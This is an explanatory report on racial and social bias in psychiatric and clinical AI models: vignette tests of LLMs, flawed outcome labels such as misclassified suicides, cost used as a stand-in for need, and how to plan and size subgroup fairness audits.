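There is less evidence on speech. *Exploring biases related to the use of large language models* describes the link between mental health and changes in spoken language as especially clear in major depression, but notes that most research on bias in LLMs has used only English. Accent, dialect and first language affect how a person sounds, so developers of a speech model would need to measure its errors in each group of speakers before using it to screen patients.

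Clinical notes contain the clinician's language as well as the patient's, and the wording can differ with the patient's race, as Chen and colleagues' readmission study showed. *Bias Detection in Emergency Psychiatry* examined the tone of notes from an emergency department. The share of negative sentences was the strongest predictor of a schizophrenia diagnosis, even after the researchers adjusted for sex, race and known risk factors. Negative sentences made up a larger share of Black patients' notes than of other patients' notes, although their number was no higher.

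The researchers treated this share as a sign that a patient had been exposed to clinician bias. That may be partly right, but a patient in acute psychosis may shout or refuse treatment, and an accurate note would sound negative too. In either case, a model trained on such notes to predict diagnoses would learn from the clinician's tone as well as the patient's symptoms.

LLMs learn from text that includes stereotypes. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into separate features. In Google's Gemma 2 models, a feature that responded to mentions of Black identity also responded to stigmatising associations. This shows that a model can link race to stereotypes internally, but a different kind of test is needed to find out whether the link changes its answers.

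### How a counterfactual test works

In a counterfactual test, researchers write a short case description, called a vignette, and make copies that differ only in the patient's race, which they may state or imply with a name. They send every copy to the model and compare the diagnoses or treatments it suggests. Since the rest of the text is identical, a consistent difference must come from the change in race.

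LLMs often give different answers to the same question, which makes bias harder to detect. Young and Matthews cite a study in which a clinical LLM changed its decision in 8.7% of pairs when researchers repeated the same prompt. Across six models, the rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Researchers call this rate the noise floor. If a model changes its answer in 10% of cases when the patient's race changes and in 9% when nothing changes, race probably has little effect. The direction of the changes also matters, because random changes should favour each group about equally often, while bias should mostly favour one.

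The cue used to signal a person's group can also affect the result. Young and Matthews describe a study of 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same group, such as a label and a name, changed models' answers in ways that only partly overlapped. If researchers use only one name for each group, they can't tell whether the model is responding to race or to something else about that name.

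### Tests with psychiatric cases

The best-known test of language models for bias in psychiatry is by Ayoub Bouguettaya and colleagues, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. According to TechTarget's *Racial bias evident in psychiatric recommendations by LLMs*, they gave ten cases covering five diagnoses to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and NewMes-15 (the article does not give version numbers for the first three). One form of each case did not mention race, one used a name common among Black Americans, and one used the same name and stated that the patient was Black. Clinical and social psychologists then rated the answers for bias.

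The diagnoses were fairly consistent, but the treatment plans were not. When the case stated that the patient was Black:

- ChatGPT and NewMes-15 left out medication for ADHD, which they had recommended when race was not stated.
- Gemini put more emphasis on reducing alcohol use in cases of anxiety.
- Claude suggested guardianship for depression, which would give someone else legal authority over the patient's decisions.

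The guardianship suggestion is the most worrying of these because it is coercive. All three changes appeared when the prompt stated the race outright. Some researchers expect the opposite, because developers train models to be careful when a prompt mentions race. But ten cases is a very small sample, and if the researchers ran each one only once, some of the changes could be noise.

McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, ran a much larger test. They wrote 1,152 vignettes, each with a heading that gave the patient's race, sex, age group, income level, English fluency and whether they lived in a city. Half described clear cases of anorexia nervosa. The other half were ambiguous, with signs such as weight loss, poor appetite and social withdrawal that could also point to depression. The researchers asked ten models for a single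 diagnosis per vignette: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, two versions of DeepSeek, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral 7B, Mistral Large, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4.

In the clear cases, the models diagnosed anorexia almost every time, whatever the heading. In the ambiguous cases, they diagnosed major depression in 24.8% of White patients, 62% of Black patients and 71% of Latine (Latino or Latina) patients. They diagnosed anorexia in 25.4% of White patients, 15.6% of Black patients, 7.4% of Latine patients and 46.4% of Asian patients. All ten models diagnosed depression more often in Black than in White patients.

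Going by the percentages in McCalla and colleagues' paper, Black patients were 2.5 times as likely to receive a diagnosis of depression. They write "over 6 times more likely", but that figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates differences when an outcome is common. The gap is still large, and noise is unlikely to explain it, because 97.5% of the diagnoses stayed the same when the researchers resubmitted some of the vignettes to eight of the models at a slightly different randomness setting.

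In 720 attempts, none of the ten models diagnosed depression in a White woman, although they did so in about half of the attempts for White men. Three of the models diagnosed depression in more than half of all the ambiguous cases, so it would be surprising if a stereotype alone explained the zero for White women. An error in assembling the vignettes could produce the same pattern, for example if the White women's cases contained different clinical details. The researchers say the clinical text was identical within each matched pair, and they have published all the vignettes so others can check. Until someone has checked, the direction of the racial gap is more reliable than its size.

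Labels other than race can also change a psychiatric diagnosis. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese LLMs. For a case of anxiety or panic attack, one of them, Qwen, listed the experts' preferred diagnosis among its top three in 98.3% of responses when the patient had little education, but in only 30.8% when the patient was highly educated. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* found that the language of the prompt also affects the output. ChatGPT-4o rated the same description as slightly more depressed in English than in Chinese (68.2 vs. 66.7) and gave a higher rating in English for how likely it was to recommend a therapist (81.2 vs. 72.3).

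### Who gets sent for a mental health assessment

An LLM can also be biased about who needs psychiatric attention. *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 500 emergency department cases, most of them ordinary complaints such as chest or abdominal pain. Nine models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2 72B and Gemma 2 9B, were given each case once without social details and once with each of 23 labels covering race, income, housing, sexual orientation and gender identity. They answered four questions about each version: how urgent the case was, what tests the patient needed, what treatment the patient needed, and whether the patient needed a mental health assessment.

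The answers to the mental health question varied most. GPT-4o was 73.3% more likely to recommend an assessment when a patient was labeled homeless than when the same patient had no label, and 40.6% more likely when the patient was labeled a transgender man. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, recommended assessments less often for Arab and Asian patients. The models rated Black patients, among other groups, as more urgent, but the difference was less than two percentage points with all nine models combined.

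The researchers published an expanded version in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, it used 1,000 cases and 32 patient backgrounds and produced more than 1.7 million answers. In its main psychiatric result, summarised in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times more often for LGBTQIA+ subgroups than for other groups.

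Sending a patient with chest pain to a psychiatrist because of a label may delay a heart test and lead staff to see a physical symptom as a psychiatric one. These risks remain even though mental illness is more common among homeless people and an extra assessment could be seen as help. The largest effects in this research concern housing, sexual orientation and gender identity rather than race.

### Do newer models show the same gaps?

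The newest evidence in psychiatry still concerns fairly old models. McCalla and colleagues published in September 2026, but they did not test GPT-5 or Gemini, and Anthropic had already retired the two versions of Claude they used. Larger models in their study were not reliably fairer. The odds ratio for depression in Black compared with White patients was smallest in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, at 2.69, and largest in Mistral Large, at 11.72.

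Tests of more recent models in other areas of medicine have found much less bias. Young and Matthews tested 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 56 cases of pain. They varied patients' race and sex, using both labels and names, and compared the results with the noise floor. None of their 1,386 comparisons between groups was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. On the 50 cases written by clinicians, ratings of pain differed by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale in 237 of 238 comparisons. An earlier study of GPT-2 and GPT-3 on the same set of cases found significant differences in treatment by race and gender.

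The opioid results are less reassuring, because Young and Matthews could not rule out racial gaps of about 20 percentage points in the first part of the study, which covered four models. The choice of model and settings mattered far more than the patient's race. Depending on that choice, the share of responses that gave the same White male patient the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93%.

*Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* found no significant racial differences in accuracy for GPT-5 when it worked from text alone. It found four small but significant differences in total for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Chance alone would produce about five significant differences in the 108 comparisons across the three models.

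Stereotypes persist, however. In *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, Xing and Gouliev (2026) asked five LLMs to invent patients with various diseases. The racial mix differed from real US figures in every model, though GPT-4.1 came closest.

These findings don't necessarily conflict with the psychiatric ones. McCalla and colleagues found racial gaps only when the case was ambiguous, and psychiatrists, who have few objective tests, see many ambiguous cases. Good results on pain or X-rays are therefore weak evidence that a model is fair in psychiatry. Finding out would require rerunning the psychiatric tests on current models.

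In one encouraging result from mental health care, Cedars-Sinai's *Can AI Improve Mental Health Therapy?* (2025) reported that its virtual therapist gave unbiased counselling regardless of a patient's race, gender or income. But according to R&D World, the patients were AI programs imitating people with anxiety or depression, and the researchers gave the therapist a randomly chosen patient profile each time. Real patients from different groups may express themselves in ways that a simulation does not capture.

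### Do vignettes tell us about real patients?

Critics point out that vignette studies measure how a model responds to a label, not what happens to patients, since a clinician may ignore a poor suggestion. McCalla and colleagues acknowledge that the format can also inflate the gap between groups. They made the models choose one diagnosis, whereas a clinician would normally ask for several possibilities. A model that listed both anorexia and depression for everyone would show no gap. Ambiguous cases also have no correct answer to compare with, so the test can show that a model treats two groups differently but not which group it treats wrongly.

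Vignettes can also understate bias because researchers hold the wording constant, while in real records it varies with race, as it did in the emergency psychiatry notes. A model that ignored racial labels could still be influenced by a clinician's negative tone. Most psychiatric vignettes are also written from a clinician's point of view, according to *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis* (2026). People who ask a chatbot about their own symptoms use their own words, and some ask because they can't afford a doctor, as Word In Black's *the algorithm may not see you* (2026) reports. No clinician checks the model's answer before those people act on it.

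The main argument for vignettes is that they isolate the cause. Only race differs in a well-made vignette test, whereas in the Toronto aggression data race was correlated with other differences between patients. The test is also cheap enough to repeat whenever a developer changes the model, and it needs no patient data.

Vignettes are good for detecting a problem but not for estimating how much harm it does. A hospital that wants to use an LLM would also need to compare its answers with what happened to real patients in each group. Young and Matthews describe a study of emergency triage that did both, changing patients' details and checking the model's decisions against the patients' actual outcomes. Race, language and insurance status did not lead to harmful changes in priority, but homelessness, substance use and a history of psychiatric illness did.

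## Why do the differences arise?

Most of the differences begin in the training data, because health services diagnose, treat and record some groups differently. Researchers call this upstream bias. Training can widen the differences, because a small group has little influence on the model. Other differences would remain even if the model predicted as well as possible, because groups differ in how common an outcome is and how widely their risks vary. An auditor needs to know the cause of a difference, since a remedy for one cause can make another worse.

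### Labels that are wrong more often in one group

A model that predicts suicide deaths is trained on the rulings of coroners and medical examiners. When they can't establish intent, they may record a suicide as an accident or as a death of undetermined intent. *Race/ethnicity and potential suicide misclassification* covered 105,946 US deaths recorded as suicides or undetermined. There were 33 undetermined deaths per 100 recorded suicides among Black people, and 14 per 100 among White people.

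Examiners look for evidence of suicide, such as a psychiatric history or a note. Deaths whose certificates mentioned no psychiatric illness had about three times the odds of being ruled undetermined. In separate data from fewer than 20 states, 31% of White people who died by suicide had left a note, compared with 18% of Black people. Poor access to care can therefore make a suicide harder both to predict and to recognise, because the person has no diagnosis for a model to use and no psychiatric history to help the examiner.

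Records of these deaths also differ between groups, though not always in the same direction. Mezuk, Kalesnikava and colleagues (2021), in *Not discussed*, examined the written summaries of 233,108 suicides and undetermined deaths. Summaries were shorter for some minority groups. Black people's files were less likely than White people's to include a summary of the police investigation, but more likely to include one based on the medical examiner's report.

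It is hard to say how many suicides are hidden in this way. The misclassification study suggests that poor data might explain much of the gap between the Black and White suicide rates, but its own figures show that undetermined deaths alone could not. If all of them had been suicides, the Black rate would have risen from 5.3 to about 7.0 per 100,000 and the White rate from 13.5 to about 15.3. The rest of the gap must be real or come from suicides recorded in some other way, such as accidents. Not every undetermined death is a suicide, and *Suicide or undetermined intent?* found that even Sweden's detailed national registers could not establish what share to count as suicides.

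Rahman, Mozer and colleagues (2022) trained software on written accounts of known suicides and homicides, then applied it to undetermined deaths (*Using natural language processing to improve suicide classification requires consideration of race*). When they trained it on all races together, it classified fewer than half of those deaths as suicides. They concluded that misclassification of Black suicides is endemic and that race-specific training data may reduce it.

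The problem also varies by place. Kitchen, Belouali and colleagues (2026), in *Geospatial suicide risk prediction in the State of Maryland*, found 21.4 undetermined deaths a year per 100,000 people between 2012 and 2020, compared with 9.3 suicides. Undetermined deaths were more common in deprived areas and areas short of medical care, and they clustered in much the same places as overdoses. A model trained on Maryland's recorded suicides would miss any suicides among those deaths.

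Schizophrenia may be overdiagnosed in Black people. *The weaponization of medicine* summarises a meta-analysis by Olbert and colleagues, which found that Black people in the United States were about 2.4 times as likely as White people to receive the diagnosis. Some of those diagnosed may have a different illness. *Racial differences in the major clinical symptom domains of bipolar disorder* suggests that clinicians may attribute symptoms of bipolar disorder to schizophrenia, and Fields and colleagues cite work on how clinicians can mistake depression or substance use for psychosis. A model trained on these diagnoses would repeat the mistakes.

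Researchers still disagree about how much of the difference is error. In Olbert's analysis, structured interviews, in which clinicians follow a set method of assessment, did not significantly reduce the gap. Rates of illness may really differ, perhaps because of hardship or discrimination. It is also possible that structured interviews miss the same things that clinicians miss without them, since nobody knows whether the interviews took account of patients' culture. A higher diagnosis rate is therefore a reason for an auditor to check the label, but it does not prove that the label is wrong.

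Models of aggression depend on what ward staff see and choose to report. If staff watch Black patients more closely, they will record more of those patients' incidents, and the base rate will look higher even if behaviour is the same. This matters for the Toronto model because differences in recorded incidents accounted for most of its racial gaps in false alarms. Checking whether the records were fair would require a count that did not depend on whom staff were watching, such as a review of video from a sample of shifts.

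### How a flawed label passes a calibration check

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients in each of two groups attempt suicide, but clinicians record 90 of the attempts in group A and only 60 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True risk | 10% | 10% |
| Recorded rate | 9% | 6% |
| Risk the model predicts | 9% | 6% |

The model understates the risk by a tenth in group A and by two-fifths in group B, but an auditor would judge it well calibrated because its predictions match the records in both groups. If staff contacted everyone with a score above 8%, they would contact all of group A and none of group B.

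The check can also make a better model look worse. Suppose another model gives everyone a score of 7.5%. According to the records, it overestimates the risk in group B, so an auditor might recommend recalibration. That would lower group B's scores to 6%, further from the true 10%.

Measured sensitivity can also be misleading. If a model flags 30 of group B's 60 recorded cases, its sensitivity appears to be 50%. But the 40 people whose attempts went unrecorded may have had little contact with clinicians, which would leave few warning signs in their records. If the model flags only four of them, it has flagged 34 of 100 cases, and its true sensitivity is 34%.

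Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that auditors can't detect errors like these in the observed data unless they know how the bias arose. An ordinary audit therefore can't reliably reveal a flawed label. Auditors can find it only by comparing the scores with a second measure of the outcome.

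### When cost stood in for need

The best-known example comes from general medicine. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra support. Its developers had left race out and trained it to predict each patient's medical costs, on the reasonable assumption that sicker people cost more to treat.

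The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients at one large hospital. The algorithm was well calibrated for cost. At the median score, care cost $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But the algorithm was biased when judged by health. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes and high blood pressure than White patients with the same score.

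This happened because less money was spent on Black patients' care. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year, so an accurate prediction of cost was bound to understate their needs. The researchers simulated a fairer list by replacing healthier White patients with sicker Black patients until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. Among patients who qualified automatically, the share who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

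A better label achieved only part of this. The researchers trained new models on the hospital's data and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores. Black patients made up 14.1% of this group when the model predicted cost and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions.

Developers of psychiatric AI make a similar choice when they treat admissions, appointments or referrals as a measure of illness. The Welsh model described earlier counted children who had never reached a service as healthy. This choice is harder to check in psychiatry, which has few equivalents of the blood tests and blood pressure readings that Obermeyer and colleagues used.

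### Unequal access and unequal recording

Access to care affects a model's predictors as well as its label. Someone who rarely sees a clinician has few warning signs on file, so they tend to get a low score however distressed they are. Coley's group gave this as one possible reason for the poor results in their 2021 study. According to Psychiatric News, they wrote that people in some groups can be less likely to receive a diagnosis or treatment because of barriers to affordable, culturally competent care and bias among practitioners.

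*Race/ethnicity and potential suicide misclassification* studied people in Tennessee's public insurance programme who had died by suicide or possible suicide. In the year before they died, 51% of the White people had used prescribed antidepressants, compared with 29% of the Black people. A model that treated antidepressant use as a warning sign would have had that sign much less often for Black patients.

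Poverty has a similar effect. *Bias in medical AI* notes that poorer patients get fewer tests for some diseases and more often receive care at several institutions, which may keep separate records. A blank in the record is therefore ambiguous. *Refocusing algorithmic fairness on feature-level bias* (Parsons, Girwar and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about Dutch general practice, where a missing diagnosis can mean either that the patient was well or that nobody recorded the illness.

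When a group's records are thin, an audit finds low sensitivity for that group, and the patients the model misses have few visits and diagnoses on file. An auditor can compare sensitivity between groups among patients with similar numbers of past visits. If the gap closes, thin records are a likely cause.

Records can also contain a warning sign that reflects an institution's behavior more than the patient's risk. One example is arrival with police, which was linked to nurses' mistaken high-risk ratings in Toronto. Suppose developers use it as a predictor, and police bring in Black people at a lower level of danger than White people. Among patients who arrived with police, Black patients would then have fewer incidents than White patients with the same score. An auditor should look for this difference, although it would disappear if staff also recorded Black patients' incidents more readily.

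### Small groups and different relations

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its total error, so a group with few cases has little effect on them. Suppose each missed appointment adds four percentage points of risk in a majority group and none in a minority group that makes up 2% of the data, about the same as Black patients' share of the pre-suicide visits in Coley's study. If missed appointments are equally common in both groups, a simple linear model with one weight for everyone will assign about 3.9 points to each missed appointment (0.98 × 4 + 0.02 × 0), which is nearly right for the majority but overstates the minority's risk by about 3.9 points each time.

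A very large dataset can still contain few people from a particular group. *Bias in artificial intelligence algorithms and recommendations for mitigation* (Nazer, Zatarah and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a kidney injury model built from the records of more than 700,000 VA patients, over 90% of whom were men.

The same predictor often means different things in the two groups, as it did in the studies of Facebook posts and phone data, and this makes the minority group's small size matter much more. If missed appointments meant the same thing in both groups, the model would learn the right weight for everyone from the majority's data.

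Parsons and colleagues found a medical example in the records of 112,872 Dutch patients, 16% of whom had a non-Western migration background. When they fitted a separate model to each group, a cancer diagnosis predicted hospital admission more strongly for the patients with a non-Western background. They suggest that these patients may attend screening less often and so be diagnosed at a later stage, but they did not test this. The same could happen with depression if clinicians diagnosed it in one group only when it was severe.

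When a predictor relates differently to the outcome in two groups, a single model will be miscalibrated for the patients who have it. An auditor who checks calibration only for a group as a whole could miss this, because scores that are too high for patients without the predictor may offset scores that are too low for patients with it.

### When a disadvantaged group gets the better score

Researchers usually expect upstream bias to lower a model's performance in the group it affects. Ladhania, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups*, found a case that may show the opposite. They studied surgical, not psychiatric, patients at the University of Michigan. A logistic regression model predicted who would still be filling opioid prescriptions three to six months after leaving hospital.

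The data covered 24,040 patients, of whom only 1,175 were Black. Even so, the model's AUC was higher for Black patients (0.93) than for White patients (0.86, P = 0.004). This surprised the researchers, because earlier studies had found that Black patients received worse pain treatment and had less access to opioids. They then tested a second model on the 11,508 patients who had not recently used opioids before surgery. Its AUC was 0.71 for Black patients and 0.59 for White patients, but this difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.075).

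Their explanation is that AUC depends on how widely risk varies within a group. Suppose two groups have the same base rate of 20%, and each patient's score equals their true risk. In group E, half the patients have a risk of 5% and half a risk of 35%. In group F, half have a risk of 15% and half a risk of 25%. The AUC is 0.73 in group E and 0.58 in group F, because people whose risks are far apart are easier to rank. In the Michigan data, Black patients varied more than White patients in predicted risk, other illnesses and neighbourhood disadvantage.

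To test this explanation, the researchers matched each Black patient with one or two similar White patients. They used a regression to estimate how likely each patient was to be Black, based on gender and nearly all the predictors in both models, and chose the White patients with the closest estimates. They then tested the original model again.

| Patients | AUC (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Black | 0.93 (0.88–0.97) |
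| White, all | 0.86 (0.85–0.88) |
| White, one match per Black patient | 0.88 (0.83–0.94) |
| White, two matches per Black patient | 0.89 (0.86–0.93) |

After matching, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The researchers found a similar pattern both with the second model and when they retrained the models on matched patients. They conclude that differences in patients' characteristics are enough to explain much of the gap.

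That conclusion is a little strong for the first model. By the published figures, matching reduced the gap from about 0.07 to between 0.04 and 0.05, so more than half of it remained. The gap also lost statistical significance partly because there were fewer White patients, which made their interval much wider.

Sensitivity and PPV were also better for Black patients, and these gaps shrank after matching too. But the false positive rate was higher for Black patients, perhaps because persistent opioid use was more common among them (26%) than among White patients (20%). If doctors used the flags to limit painkillers, they would wrongly restrict Black patients more often, even though the model had a higher AUC for them.

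### What matching can and cannot prove

Matching can show that a performance gap is linked to differences in patients' recorded characteristics, but not why those characteristics differ. Black patients in the Michigan study were younger than White patients (median age 48 versus 56), which may have nothing to do with bias. They also reported more pain, which may reflect poorer treatment. Matching adjusts for both differences in the same way, so a smaller gap afterwards doesn't prove upstream bias. Ladhania and colleagues accept this and describe their findings as consistent with upstream influences.

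Matching can't reveal a flawed label either. The researchers measured opioid use by filled prescriptions. If Black patients who needed opioids were less likely to get them, the records would understate their need, and a matched comparison would use the same records.

If a gap remains after matching, as it did between men and women in a kidney injury study that Ladhania and colleagues cite, the recorded characteristics may not fully explain it. The predictors may mean different things in the two groups, the label may be less accurate in one of them, or the groups may differ in something nobody recorded, such as income.

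A good score for a subgroup is therefore weak evidence that a model is fair. The label may be wrong, or the group's risks may be unusually easy to rank because some of its members have had much worse care than others. The same caution applies to the high AUC for Hispanic patients in Coley's study.

A poor score doesn't prove unfairness either. Pfohl and colleagues show that even the best possible model will generally perform differently across groups whose patients differ. They recommend that auditors state their assumptions about what causes the differences and compare groups after adjusting for them, as matching tries to do. But they warn that adjusted comparisons can also fail if the data leave out part of the population, which is a serious problem in mental health because many people who are ill never reach a service.

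### Would more data help?

More data of the same kind would help mainly when the training data include too few people from a group, and even then it may not be enough. Parsons and colleagues retrained their model on equal numbers of Dutch and non-Western patients (13,592 of each), but the small gap between the groups did not close. The model missed 33.3% of hospital admissions among Dutch patients and 34.9% among non-Western patients before retraining, and 32.6% and 34.4% afterwards. The original data already included about 18,000 non-Western patients, so a shortage of them was probably not the cause of the gap.

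Fields and colleagues cite research in which models trained only on Black participants still predicted less accurately for them than for White participants. They suspect that the models lacked information about stress from racism, which varies widely among Black Americans. If they are right, developers need to measure that stress as well as recruit more Black participants.

More data would not correct a flawed label. With ten times as many patients, the model in the earlier example would still estimate group B's risk as 6%, but with greater confidence. Better investigation of doubtful deaths would do more to correct the labels. Snowdon (2025), in *Hidden suicides*, recommends psychological autopsies, in which investigators interview people who knew the person who died.

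Linking data from different sources helps when records are thin. Parsons and colleagues cite a US study in which about 45% of diagnoses appeared in insurance claims but not in the electronic health record. Linking the two would fill gaps for people who received care elsewhere, but it would not add data for people who received no care.

When a predictor means different things in different groups, more data helps only if the model can weight that predictor differently for each group, either by using group membership or by including the variables that explain the difference. No amount of data would remove a gap that comes from different base rates or a different spread of risk.

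## How is a subgroup audit planned, and what can it detect?

Before seeing any results, auditors plan a subgroup audit by writing down which decision the model supports, which error would do the most harm, which groups they will compare and how large a gap they will accept. The size of the gap they can detect depends mainly on how many people in each group had the outcome. Suicide deaths are so rare that an audit of even a large health system can miss a serious gap in sensitivity, while false alarms on a ward are much easier to study.

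### Writing the plan

In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) choose the measure that matters most by considering who reads the score, when they read it, what they do next and what harm each kind of error causes. For a readmission model that triggers home nursing visits, they choose the share of missed cases. For a score that intensive care doctors use when they discuss end-of-life care with families, they choose calibration, because the doctors act on the number itself.

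The table applies the same approach to two hypothetical psychiatric models. Its figures are illustrations, not standards.

| | Suicide outreach | Ward aggression |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to call a patient | Whether to restrict a patient |
| Harm feared | Missing someone who attempts suicide | Restricting someone who would have stayed calm |
| Groups | Race and ethnicity, sex | Race and ethnicity, sex, route of admission |
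| Reference group | All other patients | All other patients |
| Primary measure | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
| Threshold | Lowest score at which staff can call everyone flagged | Score at which staff would act |
| Tolerated gap | 10 percentage points | 2 percentage points |
| Minimum data per group | About 430 people with an attempt | About 2,000 days without an incident |
| No recorded race | A separate group | A separate group |
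| Multiple comparisons | Correct across all groups | Correct across all groups |
| Who acts | Head of the outreach programme | Medical director, who can suspend the model |

*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) recommends choosing the groups to audit from published evidence, expert advice and consultation with people with relevant lived experience. Its 29 recommendations, known as STANDING Together, drew on input from more than 350 people in 58 countries.

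The reference group affects how large a gap looks. Suppose 40% of the people who attempt suicide belong to one group, and the model's sensitivity is 30% for them and 50% for everyone else. The gap is 20 points if auditors compare the group with everyone else, but only 12 points if they compare it with the overall sensitivity of 42%, which includes the group's own poor result.

The tolerated gap is a judgement about how much unequal harm is acceptable, so statistics cannot determine it. Converting the gap into a number of people helps with that judgement. If 400 people in a group attempt suicide in a year, a gap of 10 percentage points means that 40 more of them go without a call than if the model served them as well as everyone else. Inconclusive results are common, so auditors should also agree in advance what will happen if they get one. A hospital might keep using an outreach model while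 it collects more data, but refuse to use a model that predicts aggression until the evidence is better.

### What a fixed plan prevents

An auditor who has already seen the results can usually find a measure that makes the model look fair, or one that makes it look unfair. The northern California study could have supported either conclusion, because it found similar AUCs but unequal sensitivities. The auditor could also move the threshold, merge two groups or decide that a 12-point gap is tolerable. Even an honest auditor could do this, because each choice can seem reasonable at the time.

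A plan also limits the number of comparisons. Suppose an auditor compares seven racial groups with White patients on sensitivity and the false positive rate, for a total of 14 tests. If the model performs equally well in every group and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51% (assuming the tests are independent).

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, 14, so each result needs a p-value below 0.0036. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict because it is designed to keep false findings to about 5% of accepted findings on average, rather than to avoid even one. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 1 × 0.05/14, the second with 2 × 0.05/14 and so on, and accepts every result up to the last one that passes. If the three smallest p-values were 0.001, 0.006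 and 0.010 and the rest were above 0.05, the auditor would accept one result under Bonferroni and all three under Benjamini-Hochberg.

Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real gaps harder to detect. In a safety audit, missing a real gap may be worse than investigating a false one, so planning a few important comparisons is better than running dozens and correcting heavily.

### Searching for groups nobody thought of

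A plan covers only the groups someone thought to include, so it can miss the ones a model serves worst, as with the patients on quetiapine. Alderman and colleagues therefore recommend a second, exploratory analysis of other groups, either by working through a long list of characteristics or by using software that clusters similar patients.

*FAMEWS*, by Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues, presents an audit tool for intensive care alarms that groups patients by clinical details, such as the reason for admission, as well as by age or sex. It also checks whether alarms come later for some groups, because a correct alarm may come too late to help. Its significance tests are less reliable because the tool draws 100 random resamples of the same patients and tests whether the resampled results differ between groups. Drawing more resamples would make almost any difference look significant, however few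 patients there were.

In *One Size Fits None*, Roller, Hahn and colleagues ran an exploratory search on three medical models. For one that predicted deaths in intensive care, a score combining PPV and sensitivity across thresholds was 0.65 for men, 0.45 for Black patients and 0.36 for Black women. This score tends to fall when an outcome is less common, and 9% of Black patients died compared with 13% overall, so base rates may explain part of the gap. The model scored higher for Hispanic patients (0.77) than for White patients (0.62), but the difference was not significant in the researchers' test.

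Exploratory searches exaggerate the gaps they find. Suppose a model has a true sensitivity of 50% in each of 50 groups, and each group has 20 people with the outcome. There is about a 65% chance that at least one group will show a sensitivity of 25% or less by luck alone. An auditor should test that group again on new patients before treating the result as a finding.

### How many cases an audit needs

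In *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*, 0.023% of visits to mental health specialists were followed by a suicide within 90 days. An audit of 100,000 such visits would therefore contain about 23 that preceded a suicide. Suppose each of these was by a different person and the model flagged about half of them. The approximate 95% interval is:

sensitivity ± 1.96 × √[sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / n]

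Here n is the number of people with the outcome. With 23 deaths, the interval is 50% plus or minus 20 points, so the true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 30% or as high as 70%. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 5 points would require 384 deaths (1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05²), or about 1.7 million visits.

The next table shows how precision improves with more cases. The last two columns give the visits needed in each group at the overall rates for suicide deaths (0.023%) and suicide attempts (0.65%).

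| Cases in each group | Interval for a sensitivity of 50% | Interval for the gap between two groups | Visits needed, deaths | Visits needed, attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | ±20 points | ±29 points | 100,000 | 3,500 |
| 100 | ±10 points | ±14 points | 435,000 | 15,400 |
| 384 | ±5 points | ±7 points | 1.7 million | 59,000 |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | ±4 points | 4.3 million | 154,000 |

A gap in sensitivity between two groups is harder to estimate than the sensitivity of one group, because it combines the uncertainty of both estimates. An auditor needs about 385 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 10 percentage points (50% compared with 40%).

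An audit needs even more visits for groups with lower recorded suicide rates. In Coley's data, 0.56 of every 10,000 visits by Black patients preceded a suicide. At that rate, observing 384 deaths would require about 6.9 million visits by Black patients, roughly six times the number that seven health systems recorded in nine years. An audit of deaths therefore cannot measure sensitivity precisely for Black patients in any one of those systems. An audit of suicide attempts might, although the recording of attempts has problems too.

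Repeated visits by the same patient make matters worse. Coley's 3,143 pre-suicide visits came from 768 people, about four visits each. A model tends to give one person similar scores from visit to visit, so four visits provide much less information than four people. A standard adjustment divides the number of visits by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the average number of visits per person and ρ is how similar the results are within a person, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With four visits each and ρ at 0.5, the design effect is 2.5, so 384 visits give as much information as about 154 independent ones, and the interval widens from 5 points to 8. If ρ is 1, they give only as much as 96, and the interval is 10 points. Auditors can avoid making the interval too narrow by resampling whole patients rather than visits when they calculate it.

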